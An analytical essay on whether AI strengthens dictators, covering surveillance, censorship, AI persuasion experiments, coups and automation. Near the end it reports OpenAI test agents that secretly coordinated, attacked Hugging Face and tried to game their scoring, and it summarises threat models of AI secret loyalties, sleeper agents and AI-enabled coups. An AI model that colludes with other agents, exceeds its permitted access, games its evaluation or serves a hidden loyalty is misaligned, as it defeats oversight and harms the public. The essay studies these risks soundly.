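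The main example is China's response to COVID-19. The Health Code system gave each person a green, yellow or red status, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or even leave home. Some people went into quarantine with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That October, banners attacking the surveillance state and the "dictator" appeared on a bridge in Beijing.

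Protests spread to several cities in November. Many demonstrators held up blank sheets of white paper to express dissent without using forbidden words, and the demonstrations became known as the White Paper protests. On 7 December the government announced its biggest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began. At the same time, the authorities detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed discussion of what had happened.

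The swing from strict control to sudden retreat fits the theory, but the episode is weaker evidence for it than Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest. The Health Code assessed people's risk of infection, not their loyalty. Most of the anger was about the lockdowns, which people would have resented even if the system had made no mistakes. In Henan the problem was deliberate misuse rather than statistical error. The protests show that a system for tracking individuals can't do much once thousands of people act together, though it may still help the police find them afterwards.

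### Whether better AI solves the problem

Better models can reduce how often a system misses organisers and how often it wrongly flags other people. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. Any imperfect system does have to trade one kind of error against the other, but the size of the problem depends on the error rates. In a country of 10 million people with 1,000 organisers, a system that caught 99 percent of the organisers and wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of everyone else would flag about 2,000 people, half of them organisers. A ruler can manage without a perfect police state, which may be impossible.

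Adding a second check can achieve much the same without improving the first system. Suppose an AI agent examines the messages, movements and contacts of all 101,000 people on the loose threshold's list. If it keeps 95 percent of the organisers and clears 99 percent of the others, about 1,940 names are left, nearly half of them organisers. The government has then missed only 60 organisers, compared with 400 under the strict threshold, which produced a list of similar length.

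In the past such checks would have taken too many people. If one officer needed a day for each name, the first list would keep about 440 officers busy for a year. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, gives the example of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch about 16 million people, or roughly one watcher for every 60 inhabitants. Page warns that a totalitarian state could now assign an AI agent to every citizen. Automated checks can also go unnoticed. A person who never learns that a machine read their messages has no new grievance, so a false alarm does the government little harm until the police act on it.

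The second check works this well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the first system flagged a woman because her brother is an activist. An agent that reads her messages will find that she talks to an activist every week, and it may count this as further evidence against her. If the agent cleared only 80 percent of the innocent people, about 20,000 would remain on the list, and fewer than one in twenty people on it would be an organiser.

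People also change their behaviour when they know what the police are looking for. Protesters in Hong Kong used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras, and Russian activists have tried make-up that confuses facial recognition. Others use coded language or leave their phones at home. A model that uses context should detect new slang better than a list of banned words does, but it can't analyse a conversation that left no record. Experienced organisers are likely to take the most care, so the system catches a smaller share of them.

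Anastasopoulos and Lian's third objection is that officials distort the data. Local officials hide unrest when the leadership rewards calm and exaggerate threats when it rewards vigilance. AI may help rulers with this problem. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, points out that an AI system could detect a change in a local official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have interests of their own.

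Better AI therefore weakens the dilemma without removing it. The dilemma also matters only to a ruler who suffers consequences for punishing innocent people. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities detained Uyghurs on a large scale based on crude and often arbitrary signs of guilt, including facial expressions. They showed little concern about false positives, perhaps because Uyghurs are a minority with little power to retaliate.

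### Why revolts surprise everyone

Surveillance can work even when nobody is watching, because people who believe that a system sees everything will censor themselves. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking. But the bluff also keeps the ruler from learning what people think, because they are afraid to say it.

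When people hide their real political views because stating them is dangerous, the economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification. Citizens cheer at rallies and praise the leader to their neighbours. Each may privately want change, but sees only the others cheering and concludes that nobody else wants it.

This helps explain why revolts are hard to foresee. Imagine a town of ten people who all dislike the government but differ in courage. Anna will protest whatever happens. Boris will join once he sees one protester, Clara once she sees two, and so on up to the tenth person, who needs to see nine. When Anna starts protesting, Boris joins her, then Clara, and soon all ten are protesting.

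If Boris needs to see two protesters instead of one, Anna protests alone, because nobody else is willing to be second. The police take her home, and the town looks loyal. People in both versions of the town have the same opinions and almost the same courage, and no one could have told the two apart the day before the protest. Even Boris may not have known how many people he needed to see. A small event that makes one person slightly bolder can therefore start a revolt in a quiet country, surprising the government, the opposition and the protesters themselves.

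AI could help a ruler learn what people really think despite their public displays of loyalty. People confide in private messages and, increasingly, in chatbots, and Page lists conversations with AI among the things a totalitarian state could monitor. But people who know this will start to hide their views there too. Anastasopoulos and Lian believe that a government that trains its systems on data from a frightened population will learn mostly from evasive and censored signals. They may underestimate how much people reveal unintentionally through their movements, purchases and friendships, though nobody has yet shown that this information reveals political opinions reliably enough to predict a revolt.

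Even perfect knowledge of opinions would not be enough, since all ten people in both towns oppose the government. The ruler would also need to know how each of them reacts to the others. Removing Anna is much easier. The arrests in Moscow before public holidays removed people like her, and they required only a list of people who had protested before.

Surveillance fails to contain dissent when a new grievance turns many people into dissidents at once, as the lockdowns did in China. After the protests of 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but women continued to defy it. In January 2026, millions of Iranians joined protests across all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people. The cameras had not prevented the uprising, and the government's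 survival depended on whether armed men would obey orders to shoot.

### Censorship and persuasion

Censorship can stop Boris from finding out that Anna is in the square. AI filters can remove posts within moments and replace them with other material. Since March 2022, Chinese regulators have also required large platforms to register any recommendation algorithm that could affect public opinion, and to report changes to it. The state can therefore influence what people see as well as what they may say.

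Filters are weakest against new content. The blank sheets of paper worked partly because they contained no words to block. Censors can block a new symbol only after people have started using it, and Carrozza and colleagues note that a post can spread widely within hours. Deleting the post may even alert people that something important has happened. Carrozza and colleagues add that constant surveillance and censorship may reduce trust in the government, and that research has linked low trust to more protest. Censorship also doesn't remove the causes of many Chinese protests, such as unpaid wages, polluted water and seized land.

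A ruler who could make people sincerely agree with the government would have less need for censorship. AI is already very persuasive when people talk with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

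AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, and the researchers had paid them to prepare. After eight hours of coaching with the same AI system, they were still 4.1 points behind. They matched it only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a human. The AI's advantage seems to come from making more factual claims, about 37 in a conversation at full speed compared with about 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

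Participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while one with a professional fundraiser raised it by less than 7 pence. But the effect of AI on political attitudes mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

These participants had agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested whether a chatbot could influence people during ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, it covertly argued with some of them about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It took the side each person had opposed beforehand and raised the subject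 only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Others used a normal version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also calculated how each would affect a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500. The hidden campaign would shift the result by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would shift it by 21 points.

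The main difficulty was that the subject rarely came up. It appeared in only about 3.4 percent of the conversations, and four in ten of the targeted users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation topics to the site. People who did encounter it usually saw only a sentence or two, and those who probably gave the chatbot more chances to raise it were no more persuaded than the rest. The targeted group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

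A determined government might build a more persuasive chatbot than the one in this experiment. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept theirs restrained, changing only its instructions rather than training it to persuade. They point out that a company that pushes harder risks losing customers and attracting regulators. A state that blocks foreign chatbots and controls the domestic ones has less to fear from either. But most people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot, and those who know that it represents the government may not believe it. Both experiments took place in democracies, so their results may not hold where the state controls every source of information.

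Persuasion can also help rulers without changing anyone's opinion of the government. If AI accounts flood a network with praise for the government, Boris may conclude that nobody else would join Anna. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence campaigns already use AI to converse with the public. They also warn that the companies supplying the technology could decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. That would give these companies influence even if everyone had equal access to the models.

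### AI in the hands of citizens

Page also describes a more hopeful case, in which AI helps citizens watch their rulers. Most people don't have time to check whether a politician's claim is true or contradicts the politician's statements from three years ago. An AI agent could check almost instantly, and politicians who expected this might make fewer dubious claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also think cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer opponents.

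There is some evidence that AI can inform people. Page cites an experiment with around 3,000 participants in which those who used AI to investigate political questions became better at telling true information from false. But people who used an ordinary internet search improved about as much, so AI may do more to save effort than to improve what people know.

In 2016 a group of activists in Brazil launched *Operação Serenata de Amor*, a project that uses software called Rosie to find suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publish them. Rosie's mistakes do less harm than a police system's would, because a false alarm only leads someone to take another look at a receipt.

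Page's hopeful case depends on AI agents that serve the people who use them, and he thinks this requires competition and transparency among AI companies. A government that controls the country's chatbots can stop them from checking its claims. It also decides which records to release, so it can withhold the expenses activists want to check. Exposing a corrupt official achieves little if voters can't remove him and no court will hear the case.

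## Replacing the soldiers and officials who can refuse orders

A ruler can use surveillance to decide whom to arrest, but somebody still has to make the arrests. The outcome of many political crises has therefore depended on whether soldiers, police and officials defected. Most of Eastern Europe's communist governments fell with little bloodshed in 1989, partly because their troops did not fire on the crowds. If a ruler could replace troops with machines that always obeyed, a crowd in the capital would be much less of a threat.

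### Why officers join the side they expect to win

A soldier who joins a revolt may be executed if it fails, but officers who defend the government may go to prison if it succeeds. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied how officers choose sides, using about 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a list of 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others are doing.

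Other accounts treat a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as an election, which the more popular side wins. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a review of the book, gives an example of the second mistake. The reviewer had argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed that most people there rejected military rule. She now accepts that such surveys poorly predict whether people will support a coup when one happens.

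Singh models the officers' choice with a game called the battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Suppose a colonel has to decide whether to join a coup. Ending up on the same side as the rest of the army is worth 2 to him if it is the side he prefers, and 1 if it is the other. Ending up on the opposite side costs him 10, because it means prison or a gunfight with fellow soldiers. Let p be the chance, as he sees it, that the rest of the army will back the coup. If he sympathises with the plotters, his two options are worth

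joining: 2p − 10(1 − p)

staying loyal: (1 − p) − 10p

Joining is better if p is above 11/23, or about 48 percent. For a colonel who prefers the government, the same calculation gives 12/23, or about 52 percent. The two men disagree about who should rule, but they will make the same choice unless p is between 48 and 52 percent. Their politics would matter more if the penalty for ending up on the wrong side were smaller. With a penalty of only 1, the thresholds would be 40 and 60 percent.

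Plotters therefore try to convince officers that the coup has already succeeded. According to a review of the book in Australian Outlook, they bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has joined them, a tactic Singh calls "making a fact". This is why plotters so often seize the radio station early. It may also help explain why coups led by senior officers succeed more often, since a general who claims the army's support is easier to believe than a sergeant who does.

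The theory also explains why most coups kill few people. Officers told Singh that they did not want to sacrifice their men for a lost cause or order them to fire on other soldiers. Once one side looks certain to win, the rest give up or join it.

But controlling the news doesn't guarantee that a coup will succeed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that Turkish soldiers took over the state broadcaster, CNN Turk and a leading newspaper in 2016, and their coup still failed. Singh responds that the message must also be convincing. Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela had wide support but failed because the plotters broadcast a garbled message. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the news and confused the senior command, until middle-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested them. The review attributes that failure more to loyalty than to messaging, and adds that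 a popular government may be harder to bluff against.

These objections are reasonable, but they concern what shapes officers' expectations. The Soviet coup of August 1991 had the support of the top military leaders and collapsed anyway, so rank and firepower are not enough on their own. Whether officers act from loyalty, fear or calculation, a ruler depends on people who can refuse orders.

### Madagascar and Iran

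Protests began in Madagascar on 25 September 2025 over power and water cuts. Young people organised them without central leadership, and the demonstrators soon demanded that President Andry Rajoelina resign. On 11 October an army unit called CAPSAT sided with them and urged the rest of the military to do the same. The unit took the capital with little resistance, and Rajoelina fled the country. The unrest killed 22 people and injured more than 100.

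CAPSAT soldiers had also mutinied in 2009, against President Marc Ravalomanana, and helped put Rajoelina in power. By one count, about 600 soldiers in an army of 13,500 took part. Officers who heard in 2025 that CAPSAT had changed sides knew that the earlier mutiny had succeeded, which probably made them less willing to defend the president. But soldiers who can refuse an order can also take power for themselves. The protesters didn't get a democracy. CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, became president, with elections scheduled for September 2027.

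In Iran the security forces stayed loyal to the government. Protests over rising prices and a falling currency began on 28 December 2025 and spread to 210 cities, and many protesters called for the end of the Islamic Republic. The government shut down the internet nationwide while its forces shot protesters, and by 16 January it had put down most of the unrest. Smaller protests followed in February and March, and a new wave began on 17 November 2026.

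Estimates of the death toll range from about 3,000 to 36,500. The highest comes from Iran International, a broadcaster based abroad and critical of the government. Time magazine reported about 30,000, citing local health officials. The lowest tally circulating in late January was 6,488, and the deaths recorded by then included 209 people on the government's side. Even 3,000 deaths would be more than a hundred times the toll in Madagascar.

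Little is known about what Iranian soldiers and police were thinking, so any explanation of their obedience is partly guesswork. The coordination account suggests that the internet shutdown helped the government, because an officer who was willing to change sides could not easily find out whether anyone else had, just as a ruler's supporters can't tell what is happening when plotters hold the radio station. The government also reportedly brought in foreign militias, whose members had no neighbours or relatives in the crowd. And Iran has the Revolutionary Guard, a separate force that exists to protect the regime and would lose a great deal if it fell.

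All these methods make defection less likely, but they are expensive and can fail. Foreign fighters want payment, and a privileged guard can turn on the ruler it protects. Iran's leaders still depended on thousands of people to keep shooting.

### How AI could reduce the number of people a takeover needs

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a state, including an established democracy. The AI they consider surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons development, and can also control robots that replace soldiers. They worry most about the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

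One danger is a workforce of AI systems loyal to a single leader. A ruler who orders a thousand soldiers to fire on a crowd needs most of them to obey, and each can see what the others are doing. If machines did the job, the ruler would need only the people who run and maintain them. Forethought imagines a country rushing to buy military robots because of tension with a rival. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Their developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, without making clear which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations, the robots would carry out an illegal order.

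Human soldiers, like AI systems, often receive unclear orders. But a thousand soldiers will interpret an order in different ways, and a few will refuse it, which may encourage others to refuse. Copies of the same AI system would probably all interpret it the same way. This could also protect the public, because if the copies were trained firmly enough to put the law first, they might all refuse an illegal order. A great deal would therefore depend on how the systems are trained, which only a few people might decide. For this reason, Forethought's proposed safeguards include rules that AI systems must follow the law.

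AI could also replace government officials, who can resist a policy by resigning, leaking documents or working slowly. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential directives first and only minimally check whether they are legal. When some officials resign in protest, the president replaces them with more AI. After a takeover, a ruler could also replace the supporters who helped him. In coalition theory's terms, he would then need fewer people to keep power than he had needed to gain it.

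A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. It would reduce the number of people who have to know about a plot. Every human conspirator is someone who might talk. If each has an independent chance q of giving the plot away, n people keep the secret with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each participant independently has a 5 percent chance of exposing a plot, one involving 50 people has less than an 8 percent chance of staying secret, while one involving three people has an 86 percent chance. A single AI system can run as many copies, so a few compromised systems could provide a large workforce without anyone having to recruit it. Forethought warns that AI systems that help develop their successors might pass a secret loyalty on to them.

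Researchers have built demonstration systems, called sleeper agents, that hide their real aims until they have a chance to act on them. This is evidence that hidden aims are possible. Hiding them in an army's equipment would be much harder, because the equipment would have to pass tests run by people with every reason to be suspicious. Forethought expects careful testing but doubts that it would be enough if the developer were far ahead of the people checking its work. The risk would be highest at a company where AI systems had replaced most of the engineers, because few people would be left to notice a hidden aim.

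The last of the three dangers is that a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. A plot against a government normally needs strategists, lawyers, engineers and propagandists, any of whom might refuse to help or might warn the authorities. Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or even billions of copies of systems as efficient as the human brain. Someone with exclusive access would have an enormous expert staff without persuading anyone to join, while everybody else would have to respond with weaker tools. The plotters might not need to defeat the whole army, since small forces have carried out successful coups when the rest of the army did not intervene.

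These dangers could reinforce one another. For example, a head of state with exclusive access to the best systems could ask them how to get loyal AI into the armed forces.

All of this assumes AI far more capable than what existed when Forethought published its analysis in April 2025. Software has advanced quickly since then. The leading companies have stronger models than the public does, so a mild form of exclusive access already exists. Building robots that can do everything a soldier does will still take a lot of technical progress. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which might fall below $1 with mass production. If software stays ahead of robotics, rulers may be able to replace many of their analysts and officials well before their infantry.

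### What an automated army would still depend on

CAPSAT manages the Malagasy army's logistics, technical operations and personnel, and is not a front-line combat unit. Its part in the fall of two presidents suggests that a ruler who replaced only front-line soldiers would still depend on support staff. Drones and robots need fuel or electricity, spare parts and repairs. They also need advanced chips, most of which come from a single company in Taiwan, so few governments could replace their machines without help from abroad.

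Support workers, however, put pressure on a ruler more slowly than soldiers do. A soldier who refuses to shoot can change the outcome within minutes. If mechanics stop work, the machines may run for days or weeks, and a country with a stock of spare chips might manage for years. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful once the plotters have held power for seven days, and an automated force could probably last that long on its supplies. Dependence on fuel and parts is therefore a bigger obstacle to holding power for years than to seizing it. That dependence would shrink if robots learned to do the repairs.

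Rivals could also intervene. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in capability. A company that tried to use its best system against the state would face opponents with systems almost as good. Cotra expects countries to rely increasingly on AI to defend themselves against other people's AI, much as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars.

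A lead of a few months might become decisive, though, if AI began to speed up AI research dramatically. Cotra thinks the situation would then be extremely precarious even if every system did what its owners wanted. Rival companies are also a weak defence against a head of government, who can give them orders, offer them contracts or threaten them with prosecution. People who might resist a takeover have the same problem as the colonel deciding whether to join a coup. A minister, a general and the head of an AI company might each act against an illegal order, but only if they expected the others to. A plot that stayed hidden until its last stage would give them very little time to find out.

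### Whether AI systems would obey

A ruler who relies on AI also has to trust that it will do what he wants. The best recent evidence that this trust could be misplaced comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

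Mistakes in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible to complete. These agents began looking for ways to cheat and hoped information held by Hugging Face would reveal how the test was scored. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. They joined anyway because they expected it to be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack got going quickly took part. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

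The agents broke their operators' rules together, so a fault that affected one copy affected hundreds. This is a worrying precedent for a would-be dictator, because an army of machines might likewise go wrong all at once.

It is much less reassuring for everyone else. A soldier who refuses to shoot puts his conscience or his own safety ahead of his orders. The OpenAI agents recognised that what they were doing was wrong but did it because it seemed to serve their goal. A machine with that tendency might disobey a ruler's order to stay within the law but obey one to suppress a protest.

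The evidence is also limited because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long records. They did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Greenblatt (2026), an investigator who summarised the findings, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and mostly wanted to fool the software they believed would grade them. Their behaviour is evidence that developers can lose control of groups of AI agents, but it falls well short of a rebellion.

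In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal theorist Scott Veitch goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states control people largely through the threat of punishment, and nobody can imprison an AI agent or frighten it into confessing. They also rely on loyalty to the nation or the party, which a machine can only imitate. Veitch adds that AI can cross borders easily and help a government's enemies hack its systems. If it also makes many workers redundant, the government will face more discontented citizens.

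Veitch is right that the money and fear dictators have long used to keep generals in line wouldn't work on software. But Veitch moves too quickly from the absence of real loyalty to the absence of control. A ruler doesn't need machines to feel loyalty if they reliably follow orders, and he can have an unreliable machine retrained or switched off, whereas a disloyal general may have friends in the army. However, the ruler can't easily check that the training has worked, especially if the system secretly serves the company that built it. A dictator who replaced his generals with AI might end up depending on a handful of engineers.

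Doubts of this kind may stop some rulers from handing their security to machines. Others may take the risk, especially if they expect their own officers to remove them soon. Forethought considers a coup staged with AI systems that only appear obedient. The coup might succeed and the systems might later seize power for themselves, in which case the dictator would lose power without the public regaining it.

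### Estimates of the risk

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (November 2026), which also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, an author using the name nonplus estimates a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century. It also assumes that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

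More than half of the risk that nonplus describes involves heads of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government joining forces with a top AI company. Routes involving a company leader account for only about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could step in. This fits the history of coups, in which people who already command others have an advantage. A president can give an order through the normal channels, and officials will usually expect their colleagues to follow it.

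nonplus gives wide ranges for these figures and explains that they combine gut estimates with a simple model, which takes more detailed gut estimates as its inputs. No comparable takeover has ever happened, so they can't be checked against past cases. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, because it comes with reasons that readers can examine.

The 23 percent estimate assumes both superintelligence this century and a solution to alignment. Someone who saw a 40 percent chance of both happening would multiply the two figures and get about 9 percent. That result leaves out worlds in which alignment fails, where AI systems might take control, and worlds without superintelligence, where a dictator with more ordinary AI might still become very hard to remove from power in a single country.

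## How automation weakens the public's bargaining power

Soldiers and officials can bring down a ruler by refusing orders. Ordinary people have also had leverage over rulers because they could revolt, strike or stop paying taxes. If machines take over people's work, the public may lose some of that leverage, and democracy may depend on it more than it appears to.

### Why elites extended the vote

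In 1831 Britain's prime minister, Earl Grey, asked parliament to let more men vote, but said that nobody was more opposed to universal suffrage than he was. Britain had been through two decades of riots, and Grey hoped that a limited reform would head off a revolution. "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow," he said. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that fear of revolution was the main reason elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer men the vote.

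Giving the poor the vote was an expensive concession, because they were the majority and could vote to tax the rich. Temporary payments would have been cheaper. But a crowd is dangerous only at certain times, such as during a slump or after a lost war, and the public knew that the payments might stop once the danger had passed. The vote was harder to take back, and it let people set taxes in quiet years too.

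Suppose a country's income is 100 a year, of which the public gets 40 and a small elite gets 60. A revolution would destroy half the economy and give the public the other half, so the public would have 50 a year from then on. To prevent a revolution, the elite must give the public at least another 10 a year.

Suppose also that taxes can move at most 20 a year from the elite to the public, because the rich would hide their income from anything heavier, and that people have a chance to revolt in only one year out of five. If the elite paid the full 20 in those years and nothing in the others, the public would average 44 a year, which is less than a revolution would bring. With the vote, people could tax the elite every year and have 60. The elite would keep 40, which is better than losing everything. Payments alone can prevent a revolution only if

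40 + 20q ≥ 50

where q is the proportion of years in which the public could revolt. (For simplicity, this counts future income as equal to present income.) Here q has to be at least one half.

This means that a public that can often threaten revolt is less likely to get the vote. The elite will have to keep paying it anyway, so people can believe a promise of future payments. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why the German government, facing the largest socialist party in Europe in the late nineteenth century, set up a welfare state and kept control. Men over 25 could vote, but landlords controlled voting in the countryside, and parliament could not appoint ministers. Germany became a full democracy only in 1919, after its defeat in the First World War.

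In Britain, riots in Hyde Park in July 1866 preceded a reform that expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. Sweden stayed out of the First World War, but its Conservatives gave way on voting rights in 1918, when workers protested at home after revolution in Russia and upheaval in Germany.

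Other explanations fit some of these events. Elites may have come to believe that denying most people the vote was unjust, and Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values mattered most when British women got the vote. But Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, so they don't easily explain why Germany and Sweden democratised so much later than Britain. Parties may also have been competing for new voters. But Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed the British reform of 1867 and then lost the next election. The reform increased the electorate by 145 percent in the towns and only 45 percent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong. A party can misjudge its own interests, so the defeat doesn't settle what Disraeli wanted. Acemoglu and Robinson also describe the evidence from the United States as more mixed.

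### What automation does to the threat of revolt

AI could change both sides of the public's calculation. Automated security forces would make a revolt longer and more destructive, so the public would gain less from it. Automation could also reduce what people earn from work, which would leave them with less to lose. National income stays at 100 in each of these cases:

| | Public's income now | Public's income after a revolt | What the elite must concede |
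|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Automated repression | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Automated jobs | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Both | 20 | 30 | 10 |

If automation only strengthens repression, a revolt destroys 70 percent of the economy and leaves the public with 30 out of 100. People already have 40, so the elite can ignore them. If automation then cuts the public's income to 20, people would gain by revolting, and the elite must offer them another 10 to prevent it. In general, if s is the public's share of income and d is the share of the economy that a revolt destroys, the public gains from a revolt when 1 − d is greater than s.

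The two effects work in opposite directions, but they don't cancel out. The elite concedes 10 both with no automation and with both kinds, but the public ends up with 50 without automation and 30 with both kinds. Losing their wages gives people a stronger motive to revolt without making a revolt any more rewarding. If repression became so effective that a revolt would destroy 90 percent of the economy, people would have no reason to rebel until their income fell below 10.

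The outcome also depends on whether machines take over jobs or repression first. If jobs are automated first, the public can demand 30, but taxes can transfer at most 20. Even giving people the vote would not satisfy them, so the model predicts a revolution. If repression is automated first, the public loses its leverage while most people still have jobs, and may not notice.

If surveillance lets the police break up opposition groups early, the public will rarely, if ever, be able to revolt. In the model, people who do get a chance then have more reason to insist on the vote, because they expect any payments to stop soon.

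Acemoglu and Robinson assume that every revolution succeeds and that everyone takes part, so their model leaves out the problem of who goes first. Adding a risk of failure has much the same effect as adding destruction. For example, a 60 percent chance of getting 50, with nothing if the revolt fails, is worth 30 on average. It is also unclear how much of an AI economy a revolution would destroy. Rebels could capture a data centre intact, though they can't seize a lawyer's skills, but the owners might still lock them out of the software or run it from another country.

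### Taxes, strikes and armies

Revolutions are rare, and people have more routine ways to put pressure on a government. A state funded by taxes needs its citizens to earn money and declare it. It also has a financial reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because healthy, educated workers produce more. In the example, with a flat tax of 30 percent, the government would lose 12 of its 30 in revenue if the public refused to pay any tax. Once automation had cut the public's income to 20, the same refusal would cost the government 6.

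Strikes also lose force if an employer can use machines instead, but partial automation can make them more powerful. A port where machines do nine-tenths of the work may still stop if the remaining workers walk out, and those workers may have more leverage than the larger workforce had before automation. They could use it to help the public or, just as easily, to raise their own pay.

Mass armies gave ordinary men something else to bargain with. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men in 1918, in the last year of a war it had fought with conscripts. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that mobilised mass armies in the First World War raised taxes on the rich much further than others did. But tsarist Russia and the Soviet Union both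 conscripted millions of men without letting them choose the government. A state that needs soldiers may have to offer them something in return, or may simply force them to serve, but it needs to do neither if it fights with drones instead.

### What oil-rich states show

Oil-rich countries are the nearest thing to a test, because oil can fund a government while employing very few people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for income. He found some support for three explanations: governments with oil taxed lightly and spent generously, they could afford more repression, and fewer of their people moved into the industrial and service jobs that tend to give workers political influence.

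Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Countries with oil may be authoritarian for reasons that predate it, as in the Gulf, where ruling families were in place before the oil money arrived. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, some back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in many tests they became more democratic. In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen re-examined the same data and concluded that oil began to hold back democracy only around 1980. Governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies during the 1970s, which gave rulers a much larger share of the money.

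If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the money as well as how much there is. Existing institutions matter too. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that oil does more to protect autocrats than to overthrow democracies. Some oil-rich autocracies do provide for their people. Kuwait gives its citizens public jobs and subsidised services, but they can't vote out the ruling family. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, they receive payments but have no means to guarantee that the payments will continue.

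Oil is an imperfect guide to AI, partly because oil states still need soldiers, police and officials, and AI could reduce that need as well. But a government would receive AI revenue less directly than oil revenue. Most of it would go first to private companies, many of them abroad, and the government would have to be able to tax them.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that advanced AI could affect whole societies the way oil is supposed to affect petrostates. They start with large companies, where they describe "pyramid replacement", in which AI replaces staff from the bottom up. Suppose an AI system does a junior employee's work 20 percent faster and 10 percent better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the employee costs. Most companies would not fire everyone at once. They would hire fewer juniors, and almost none once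 the next system arrived. A recession or a bad quarter would then give them a reason to lay off the juniors they still had. Better systems would replace managers until only the top executives were left, and a few boards might eventually replace them too. Companies that refused would lose business to cheaper competitors.

Automation would stop talented people without money from rising by selling their skills, so those who already owned capital, natural resources or AI systems would keep their advantage. States and companies would get their income from those assets and have less reason to care whether ordinary people were educated, healthy or satisfied. The unspoken bargain in which governments look after people who produce and pay taxes would break down, and most people would lose their influence, either gradually or suddenly.

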